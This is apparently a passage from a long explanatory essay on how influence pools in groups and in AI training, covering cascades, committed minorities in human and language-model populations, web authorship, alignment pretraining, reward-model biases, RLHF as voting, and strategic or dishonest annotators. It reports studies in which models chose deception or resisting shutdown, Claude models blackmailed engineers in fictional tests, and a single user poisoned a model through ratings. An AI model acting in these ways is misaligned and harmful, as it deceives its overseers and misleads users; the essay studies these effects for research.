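| 3 | B | Two for A, one for B | A |
| 4 | B | Two for A, one for B | A |

Person 3 sensibly goes against their own hint. Person 4 knows that person 3 would have chosen A whatever their hint was, so they learn nothing from that choice. Everyone after them is in the same position, and they all choose A.

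A cascade begins as soon as one option is two ahead. Each pair of people agrees on the right restaurant with probability 0.36 and on the wrong one with probability 0.16, and otherwise the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong restaurant 0.16/0.52, or 31%, of the time, which makes a queue of a million people about as accurate as an independent majority vote of five. An independent majority vote of 1,001 people with the same hints would almost never be wrong.

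Two dishonest people at the front of the line can start the cascade on purpose if the people behind them assume they are ordinary customers. But cascades among people who reason correctly are fragile. Person 1,000 knows that the 999 people ahead provide only two hints' worth of evidence, so if person 1,000 were a reviewer with a 70% reliable hint, they would go against all 999.

Real people seem to reason less carefully. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) studies people who treat each earlier choice as independent evidence. After ten choices of A, such a person would put the odds in favor of A at 1.5¹⁰, or 58 to 1, when the correct odds are 2.25 to 1. Seeing more earlier choices then makes the error worse, because the person counts the same early hints more often.

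Their experiment placed people in sequences of 40. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing each predecessor's guess in 130 sparse networks and a 75% chance in 130 dense ones. The last eight people were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no guesses in the sparse networks, but only 5.7% more often in the dense ones. Accuracy over all 40 people did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network, since early guessers did better in the dense ones.

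### Does hearing others spoil a crowd's estimate?

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let them revise each answer four times. Between rounds, some students saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither. Seeing the average or the individual answers made the estimates much more alike but didn't make the group's average substantially more accurate. The students also became more confident. Anyone who judged the group's accuracy by how closely its members agreed would have trusted it too much.

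The experiment is weaker evidence against social influence than its reputation suggests. In a published reply, Simon Farrell pointed out that individual answers improved. A group's average can stay the same while its members move towards it, leaving most of them closer to the truth.

Later work found that the average itself can improve. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) put 1,360 people in groups of 40. Where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate, because people with better first guesses revised their guesses less. For example, if half the group starts at the true value of 100 and half at 140, the average is 120. If the first half moves a fifth of the way to that average and the second half moves three fifths, they end at 104 and 128, and the new average is 116. In groups where one person was connected to everyone, the average moved towards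 that person's guess, which made it more accurate only when the truth lay in the same direction. DeGroot's model predicts this, and Ye and Zino cite the study as validating the model.

Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to answer questions alone, then discuss them in groups of five and agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual first guesses. The groups were small and separate, so one persuasive person could mislead only four others. Whether influence hurts accuracy therefore seems to depend on who gets the extra weight and whether parts of the pool stay independent of the rest.

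### Committed minorities

Unlike an estimate, a *convention*, such as a greeting or the name for a new object, has no true value to settle near. People mainly want to do what others do, so each person who switches gives the others a reason to switch, and a small group may be able to convert everyone.

Jierui Xie and colleagues (2011) modelled this with the *naming game*. Each person keeps a list of names for an object. A speaker says one name from their list at random. If the listener also has that name, both delete all their others. If not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with only the name B, except a *committed minority* whose lists only ever contain A.

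The outcome depends on whether the minority exceeds about 10% of the population. Just below that share, the population settles into a mixture in which about 65% know only the old name and 16% know both. Only a very unlikely run of conversations would end this mixture, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. Above 10%, everyone adopts the new name, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the population. Because the threshold is a share, a group of fixed size becomes too small to convert the population as the population grows. In an evenly divided vote, by contrast, the share a bloc needs to sway the result shrinks as the number of voters grows.

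Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested this with people. Ten online groups of 20 to 30 members first agreed on a name for a face in a photograph, earning money when paired members gave the same name. Confederates then pushed another name. They failed when they made up less than 25% of the group and generally succeeded at or slightly above that share. In one case, a single extra person made the difference. With only ten groups, 25% is a rough estimate, and it applies to one particular game. Estimates of the threshold from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 40% for the treatment of women in corporate leadership.

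Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. Agents (copies of a model acting as players) were paired, and each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. They remembered only their last few rounds. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (a majority). In one case, the agents abandoned their convention without any committed agents.

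The letters explain much of this range. The agents showed no clear preference on their first move, but they reacted differently to the same experience when the letters were swapped. In one model, an agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, returned to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences build up over many conversations until one letter is much harder to dislodge, but testing a single agent's first choice would not reveal them.

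### What sets the threshold

The threshold for changing a population's convention depends on both the current convention and its replacement. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this threshold for many pairs of words for emotions, colours and shapes. With a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the population from one emotion word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. In large populations, the threshold settled at a constant share of agents, as in Xie's model.

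Since the thresholds differ so much, a committed group may do better by going through a third convention. If moving from A to B directly takes 60% of the population, but A to C takes 20% and C to B takes 25%, a group of 25% can succeed in two stages. Flint and colleagues found routes of this kind, including some to conventions that no group could establish directly. But fewer than 10% of two-stage routes had thresholds that added up to less than the direct threshold.

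Sometimes the third convention, C, helps even when nobody promotes it. When agents could also choose C, 15% to 40% of the combinations took less effort than a direct contest, compared with 12% to 23% for the two-stage route. Committed agents could often stop early, once enough others had switched. Stopping too early was risky, and in 3% to 13% of cases the population ended up with C.

All these populations were *well mixed*, meaning any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks. The agents followed choice probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from four language models. In a network with strong hubs, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied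 the least connected positions.

These three figures are closer when converted from shares of the population to shares of conversations. If each conversation uses a randomly chosen link, an agent with ten times as many links has ten times as many conversations. Based on the published numbers of links, the committed agents would fill about 16% or 17% of the places in conversations in all three cases. For a more even network, where the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%, the same calculation gives about 13% each time. The medians combine very different models and words, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a committed group's share of the conversations matters more than its share of the population.

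For most of the models, conventions were harder to overturn in well-mixed populations than in networks with randomly placed committed agents. The median share of committed agents needed to replace GPT-4o's stronger conventions was 17% in a well-mixed population and 12% in a network where everyone had four contacts. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 24% in the well-mixed population and 31% in the network. A safety test on a well-mixed population could therefore overstate how hard a convention is to overturn, though not always.

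Results from two-word games are hard to extend to moral or political beliefs, because people have reasons for those beliefs beyond matching their neighbours, and a committed minority usually faces committed opponents. The results are most relevant where agreement is itself the goal.

### Who writes the web

People who write on the web also get very different weights. The Pew Research Center reported in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets from that group. In 2024, it reported that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok posted 98% of that group's public videos.

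This inequality does less harm to an average than one might expect. If everyone in Twitter's active quarter tweeted at one rate and everyone else at a lower one, a million users would be equivalent to about 270,000 equally weighted ones. Real activity is more concentrated than that, but the largest single share would still usually be tiny, as Golub and Jackson's condition requires. The average is at risk when heavy posters lean the same way. If a group held 1% of the accounts and each posted as much as the average member of the active quarter, the group would write about 4% of the tweets. It could write far more if posting were its members' job.

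In a small pool, one person can contribute a large share of the text. In 2020 a Reddit user noticed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for the Scots-language Wikipedia, about a third of the total. Many were English with altered spellings. If one author has a third of the weight, the pool is equivalent to at most nine equally weighted authors, however many others contribute. The same articles would have been a negligible part of the English Wikipedia, but there is little other Scots text online to outweigh the mistakes.

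Copying gives one author the weight of many. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2021) found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a web text collection widely used to train language models. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models were about 1,000 times as likely to reproduce a passage that appeared ten times in their training data as one that appeared once. They measured word-for-word recall, so their result doesn't show that opinions gain influence at the same rate. Developers now routinely remove duplicates, which works well for exact copies but less well for reworded versions of the same message.

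Developers also weight sources deliberately. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times and on its main web collection less than 0.5 times on average, so a sentence from Wikipedia counted nearly eight times as much as one from an ordinary web page.

These weights can feed back into what people write next. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to DeGroot's model. The system learns from a weighted average of people's beliefs, and people then take its output into account. In a simple version, everyone listens to everyone equally and gives the AI a fifth of their weight, and the AI replaces four fifths of its output in each round. The AI's first output then has a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, in the final consensus. A group with 10% of the people and half of the training text has 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%,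 of the influence.

Training can give under-represented groups more weight, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the right weights are hard to choose without knowing the network. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of weights reliably improves learning across the networks they consider, compared with having no AI. Separate systems that each learn from people who know a particular topic improve learning in all of these networks, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

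## What a language model takes from web text about values

If people consider an AI system's output when they form opinions, anyone who influences the system's values also influences those people's values. Some writers already have this in mind when they write. *You Should Write More Online*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that people who stop publishing online are erasing their values, preferences and goals from future language models. Gwern would pay to have his website in the training data. He also expects early texts to matter more if companies train later models on the output of earlier ones.

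As evidence that this already works, Gwern reports that current models have a "Gwern" mentor persona, which often appears when a conversation turns to the model itself. Janus, another pseudonymous writer on language models, traces the persona to Gwern's early writings about GPT-3. Gwern says he was then one of the few people seriously asking what it is like to be such a model.

Scott Alexander, who called his own writing on religion a drop in the ocean, gives two more reasons in *Writing For The AIs* to doubt that it will influence models. First, he thinks companies consider religion too sensitive to leave to the training text, so they will train their models to be neutral, and whatever else they train in will also affect the models' religious opinions. Second, an AI that thought the question through for itself could soon go further than any essay. Writing for AI is useful only if models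 do something between following their company's training and reasoning for themselves, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would give that result. He does expect a few people to have an influence by writing a great deal, for example by publishing 5,000 related novels.

*Don't write for LLMs, just record everything*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is even more pessimistic about the far future. An AI powerful enough to take over might have trained on little human writing, especially if other AI systems did most of the research that led to it. Even if a writer supplied one of the 10,000 bits that make up the AI's preferences (the post's made-up numbers), they would get far less than 0.01% of what they value, because human values are too complex for a fragment to be worth a proportional share.

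The post's more practical objection is that someone who needs help with a letter to a bank may never have heard of patio11, a blogger who writes about dealing with banks. Training a model on patio11's writing helps this person only if the model uses what it learned without being asked.

One commenter agrees that literal immortality through training data is dubious but thinks the case for leaving a mark is very strong, since everyone's shopping assistant would know who you are. According to a later reply, one person's effect on the distant future would be very small, but the same is true of having children. Another commenter notes that a fairly short prompt can make a model imitate Leo Tolstoy.

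Much of this disagreement is between claims about different things. A model may have learned a writer's views well enough to reproduce them but express them only when the prompt evokes that writer. It may also express them by default, though post-training may still remove them. The Tolstoy and Gwern persona examples are evidence of learning, and are what one would expect of a predictor that gives a source more weight in contexts resembling its writing. Alexander's drop-in-the-ocean argument is about what a model expresses by default, and his point about company training is about what survives post-training.

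### What a small group has managed

The closest thing to a test of a small group's influence is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), a study of 125 Wikipedia edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These volunteers, who include Gnauck, add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and related subjects. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the text of 118 of the edits, mixed with 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then estimated how much each passage had helped the model predict 80 queries about animal welfare.

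In all five repetitions, the ten most helpful passages were the group's edits. For queries about the same companies and people on other subjects, such as store locations, the edits made up only about half of the top ten.

This is good evidence that text about animal welfare teaches a model about animal welfare, but few people would doubt that. The random passages contained no such material, so text on the subject by anyone else might have worked as well. Brazilek and colleagues measured the model's predictions and did not test what a chatbot tells its users.

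Their argument that the effect carries over to the largest models is weaker. They compare a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with one of a trillion, give Wikipedia nine times the usual weight, and calculate that the edits would be diluted by a factor of only 1.7. But the edits made up half of the documents in their experiment, whereas they would be a tiny fraction of a trillion tokens. If each edit were 500 tokens long, the 118 edits would supply about one part in 28 million of the larger corpus, even with the ninefold weight. That might still be enough to affect answers about a company that hardly anyone else writes about.

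In a follow-up, *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried to measure opinion separately from familiarity with the subject. They fine-tuned models on sets of 100 short passages, then gave them two similarly worded answers to each of 50 questions. One answer favoured animals, while the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. Passages with explicit moral terms such as "cruel" moved a one-billion-parameter model towards the answer favouring animals, compared with neutral passages on the same topics. Hedged passages moved it away from that answer, compared with assertive ones.

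In a model seven times as large, the effect of moral vocabulary was less than half as big, and the effect of confident wording almost disappeared. Before this training, both models preferred the animal-friendly answer on 48 of the 50 questions. In the smaller model, most sets of passages weakened that preference, including several written in the more persuasive style. So a hundred passages can change a small model's preferences, but not always in the direction their author intended.

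### Flooding one topic

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger intervention. A model is *aligned* if it acts as its developers and users intend, and *misaligned* if, for example, it deceives them or resists being shut down. The web contains a lot of discussion of misaligned AI, from science fiction to safety research, and the researchers asked whether training a model on it makes the model behave that way.

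The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Only the text about AI differed. One model got the ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and some other text that matched the keywords. The other two got the ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, of AI-written articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

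The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The added documents covered 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
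| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A 1% addition therefore had a very large effect, which extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The added pretraining text was only about a ninth the size of the text the filter caught, but much of what the filter caught probably mentions AI in passing and never shows an AI making such a choice. If so, the new documents had little direct competition.

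These results don't show that a lone writer could do the same. Tice and colleagues added roughly 2,800 documents for each covered scenario, all reaching the same conclusion. If a writer produces a million tokens in a lifetime, 5.5 billion tokens is the lifetime output of 5,500 writers who all wrote only about this subject and agreed with each other.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI only at the end of pretraining, misaligned choices on covered scenarios fell to 1%, compared with 9% when they spread eleven times as much text over the whole run. Essayists can't control when a training run reaches their work.

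One collection in the study contained 5,219 public-domain works, totaling 881 million tokens, rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. This fiction had substantially less effect than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because most of a story is plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply the example of a good companion to a high-stakes decision. The targeted documents also resembled the test much more closely, which may be the main reason they did better.

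### How much survives post-training

All of these models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, on the covered scenarios, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. With a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%. The gap had been 36 points before post-training, so more than half of it remained.

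Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining did better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text, choosing the misaligned option only 21% of the time with the same prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to have learned what bad behaviour looks like before later training can target it. But when they added the same kind of text only near the end of pretraining, the model did worse than the ordinary one, at 42% or 43%. An author would therefore need to know a good deal about the training schedule to predict how a text would affect the finished assistant.

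Better post-training might achieve as much as the added text. OLMo 2, a public model of similar size that never saw these documents, chose the misaligned option 8% of the time with the same prompt. Its pretraining also differed, so post-training may not explain that rate. The study also trained each model only once, and two-option questions are a crude test of how a model would act.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the effect in a more realistic setting. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. They then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, with no safety training. On the original two-option questions, the models trained on documents about good AI and those trained on documents about bad AI still differed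 in the expected direction, but by less.

On most tests of ordinary conversation, these two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. On tests where models act as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model without shifting it toward either side.

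Anthropic had more success with its own documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that most of the safety training had consisted of chat, so when the model acted with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Further training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning.

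This qualifies Alexander's claim that company training will dominate. It probably does on subjects the company has thought of, which surely include religion, but expectations from web text can still determine what the model does on subjects the company has overlooked.

The effect of documents on later behaviour can also be very fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

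The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the cheapest crew won in violation of the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still state the rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as before, so its stated values were a poor guide to how it would assign the ships. The fragility may depend on the artificial setting, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. In other work at Anthropic, training on such documents first made later alignment training more effective at every amount tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

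### Leanings that come with the base model

A base model can also affect the tools that developers use to correct it. A *reward model* scores answers, and reinforcement learning then trains a language model to give answers that score well. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers that people have compared.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Gemma group scored words for relationships, such as "love", higher than the Llama group did, and the Llama group scored words for individual freedom and success higher. On average, the Gemma group's ten best-scoring answers contained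 five relationship words and no freedom or success words, while the Llama group's contained 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 freedom or success words. The researchers found the same difference in Llama and Gemma models that had only been pretrained.

They then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Across runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together, and both still differed from a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A striking gap also remained between a Llama and a Gemma reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

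The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps to explain why such leanings last. The standard method penalises a model for moving far from where it started. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, then the ideal result of training is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly the reward counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels:

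new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward).

Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to say "freedom" as "love". If the reward model scores them equally, the odds stay at 3 to 1 however long training continues. If the reward model has also inherited a leaning toward "freedom" that doubles the odds, they rise to 6 to 1. A leaning from pretraining can therefore enter the finished model through both the starting probabilities and the reward.

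### A minority opinion in post-training

Developers don't always use reinforcement learning, and the choice of training method affects how a minority view fares. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly give different answers. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, then trained three base models on them using five combinations of methods.

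On questions that the training had covered in different wording, the models exaggerated the imbalance. A group that supplied less than half of the examples got an even smaller share of the models' answers. Some exaggeration is expected when a model must give a single answer, because always picking the likelier one turns an average into a majority vote. But Liu and colleagues also found exaggeration in the full probabilities, so the single-answer format can't be the whole explanation.

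When the models reasoned before answering, the two groups' shares of the answers came close to their shares of the training set. This is slight evidence against Alexander's idea that a reasoning AI would outgrow its texts, since the models' answers still followed the mixture of opinions they had learned from. However, these models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are far from the superintelligence he has in mind.

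To test whether later training can remove a preference, the researchers started with versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of training on example answers, split roughly equally between the parties, could make any of them neutral. Training on balanced pairs of chosen and rejected answers changed them little, so the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral. When the training included reinforcement learning, some versions didn't become neutral with any mixture. All these preferences came from an earlier stage of post-training, so they may be easier or harder to remove than leanings from pretraining.

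Liu and colleagues also found that preferences can pass from one model to another. Smaller models picked up some of a partisan model's leaning by training on its answers to 5,000 questions about subjects such as mathematics, though the answers contained no opinions. This gives Gwern's view some support, because it is a way for the values in early text to reach models that never read it. But the partisan model had learned its leaning from a training set devoted to partisan opinions, with far more text than one essayist could supply.

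### Does a model learn humanity's average values?

A model trained on everything people have written would not necessarily end up with humanity's average values, because a small part of humanity writes most of the text. An average over that text would mostly reflect the values of this very unrepresentative group.

A model's default answer depends on which kinds of writers the prompt and the post-training evoke, so the model doesn't learn even that average. The models that Tice and colleagues trained seem to have answered as they predicted an AI would, so text about AI mattered most. Changing about 1% of the corpus moved their answers by 36 points, even though the average human opinion in it about deception or shutdown hardly changed.

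Llama and Gemma also differ in how they rank "freedom" against "love". Both learned from enormous amounts of text, and if that were enough to find humanity's average, they should roughly agree. Christian and colleagues found that this disagreement tends to grow with model size. They didn't compare either family with a survey of people, so we don't know which is nearer the average.

Alexander's argument mostly holds for religion even without the weighted average, because an essay on religion competes with many others and companies watch the result. His argument is much weaker for questions that few people have written about and no company has trained for. Gwern's best example is of this kind, because hardly anyone was writing about the inner life of language models when he began. Many people do now, so someone who started today would probably have much less effect. The persona is also anecdotal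 evidence. It shows that models can connect a writer with a way of talking, but not that they share his values when he isn't in the conversation.

### An experiment on lone writers

None of these studies tests whether one writer can change a model's default values. A researcher could test this by pretraining two models on corpora that are identical except for opposing essays on 3,000 moral questions, half of them widely discussed and half obscure. For each question, a coin toss would decide which side goes into the first model's corpus, and the other side would go into the second's. A thousand questions would get one essay each, another thousand would get ten, and the rest a hundred, all under the names of invented authors.

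At 1,000 tokens per essay, each model would train on 111 million tokens of essays, or 0.02% of a corpus the size of the one Tice and colleagues used. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so a well-funded group could afford the experiment. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides a method for adding or removing chosen documents and testing the model at intermediate steps. Adding relevant documents there generally helped models learn a fact but didn't guarantee it, and values may be even less predictable.

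The researcher would ask both models each question with and without the author's name in the prompt, then repeat this after post-training. With 500 questions of each kind at each number of essays, chance would typically produce a difference of about three percentage points between the models, so the test could detect a ten-point shift but not a one-point shift.

If the strongest version of Gwern's claim is right, the models should differ even when the prompt doesn't name the author and only one essay addressed the question. If Alexander is right, they should show no visible difference on widely discussed questions, at least until there are hundreds of essays. If the models differ only when the prompt names the author, they have learned what the writers think without adopting those views.

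## Pooling people's judgments into one reward

Unlike the writers of a model's training text, annotators tell its developer directly which answers they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. A minority of annotators can lose all its influence or gain far more than its share, depending on how the developer turns those choices into scores.

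### From comparisons to a score

The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If two answers have rewards r(a) and r(b), a person prefers the first with probability

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where e is 2.718…. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, though the reward model also brings leanings from its own pretraining.

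The formula describes one person with slightly inconsistent tastes. Real comparisons come from many people, and the reward model gets no information about who made each choice or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these unrecorded influences *hidden context*. It proves that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by *Borda count*, which is how often each answer beats the others on average.

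An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why. At the best fit, every answer x satisfies

actual average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + λ × r(x),

where λ is a small constant that stops the rewards from growing without limit. Both terms on the right are larger for an answer with a higher reward, so the answer that wins more often must have the higher reward.

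The theorem is an idealisation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's warning that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless different answers, and the data change as the model changes.

### A majority favourite that loses

In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Suppose that 100 annotators have these preferences:

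| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin. But B gets 55 + 90 = 145 points, while A gets 110 and C gets 45. The best-fitting rewards (with λ close to zero) put B about 0.53 above A, which implies that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. This happens because B's reward must also fit its unanimous win over C.

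Without C, A wins by 55 points to 45. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from A to B. C could be B with a spelling mistake that everyone notices, in which case adding a worse copy of B makes B win.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that near-copies of an answer can change the fitted rewards substantially, even when people value the copies almost equally. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. In a test with language models as annotators, it made the rewards much less sensitive to added copies. The remedy's guarantee assumes that people barely distinguish between similar answers, so it wouldn't cover the spelling mistake.

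B may deserve to win as the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. The more serious problem is that the outcome depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats head to head. Here it always chooses A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the two methods by users' average satisfaction in the worst case. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how strongly it determines people's choices. At β = 10, a person choosing between two answers that differ by 0.1 in satisfaction picks the better one about 73% of the time. At that β, Nash learning guarantees about a fifth of the highest achievable average satisfaction, which is the most any method can guarantee if each person makes one comparison. RLHF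 can guarantee no more than roughly a tenth, and much less if the model has to stay close to its starting point.

### Voting against one's own opinion

The 55 annotators who like A best can change the result by lying. If 36 of them choose C over B whenever they see that pair, B falls to 109 points and A wins with 110.

The trick can backfire. If all 55 do it, the totals are 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B. If 11 of the other 45 then also started choosing C over B, C would win with 111 points. Those 11 would prefer that to A, but the 55 would get the answer they like least.

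A single dishonest annotator can sometimes change which answer a pooled reward favors. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each annotator's values separately and add them up. In one of its examples, the first annotator cares only about one feature of an answer and the second only about another. Answer A has 0.5 units of each feature, and answer B has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. If both annotators report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. The first annotator's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make the result almost worthless for the group, however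 many annotators there are.

A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. This prevents self-interested lies but doesn't ensure a good result. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total benefit. For 100 annotators that is 1%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise that limit. Their proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem from the 1970s that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be useless.

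Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for a better result. It fits each annotator's values separately, takes the median for each feature and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Both the gain from lying and the loss of accuracy shrink as data accumulate, provided that the model can vary each feature independently. Leaving out constants, the loss is at most

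√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

for d features and n comparisons per annotator. With 10 features and 1,000 annotators, the first term is 0.1, but bringing the second down to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each person. The true loss may be far below this bound. A median also has the weakness of ignoring honest minorities.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that ordinary pooled feedback can already be strategyproof. Their conclusion differs because they assume the model chooses between two answers at random, with the probabilities that the rewards imply, so a 55–45 split of opinion produces roughly a 55–45 split of answers. On average, this affects people as if the model picked a random annotator for each question and followed that person's choice. If annotators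 choose without random error, a vote for a worse answer can only make that answer more likely. In the example with A, B and C, lying can help an annotator because the model always gives the top-scoring answer.

Following random annotators can also, in theory, lead to much worse outcomes. If a few people care intensely about something and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the majority's mild preference usually wins. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to the typical loss from keeping annotators honest.

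### When a little feedback changes a model for everyone

Many chatbots ask users to rate answers, and developers train later versions on the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single dishonest user who could only write prompts and rate the replies. Their main model had 7 billion parameters, and 200 of its 2,000 training ratings came from this user. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over another statement up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

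For false financial news, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share. Even with 100 honest ratings for every dishonest one, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest ratings were about other subjects and so did little to counteract the dishonest ones. This fits the idea that a planted signal fades only when other data contradict it.

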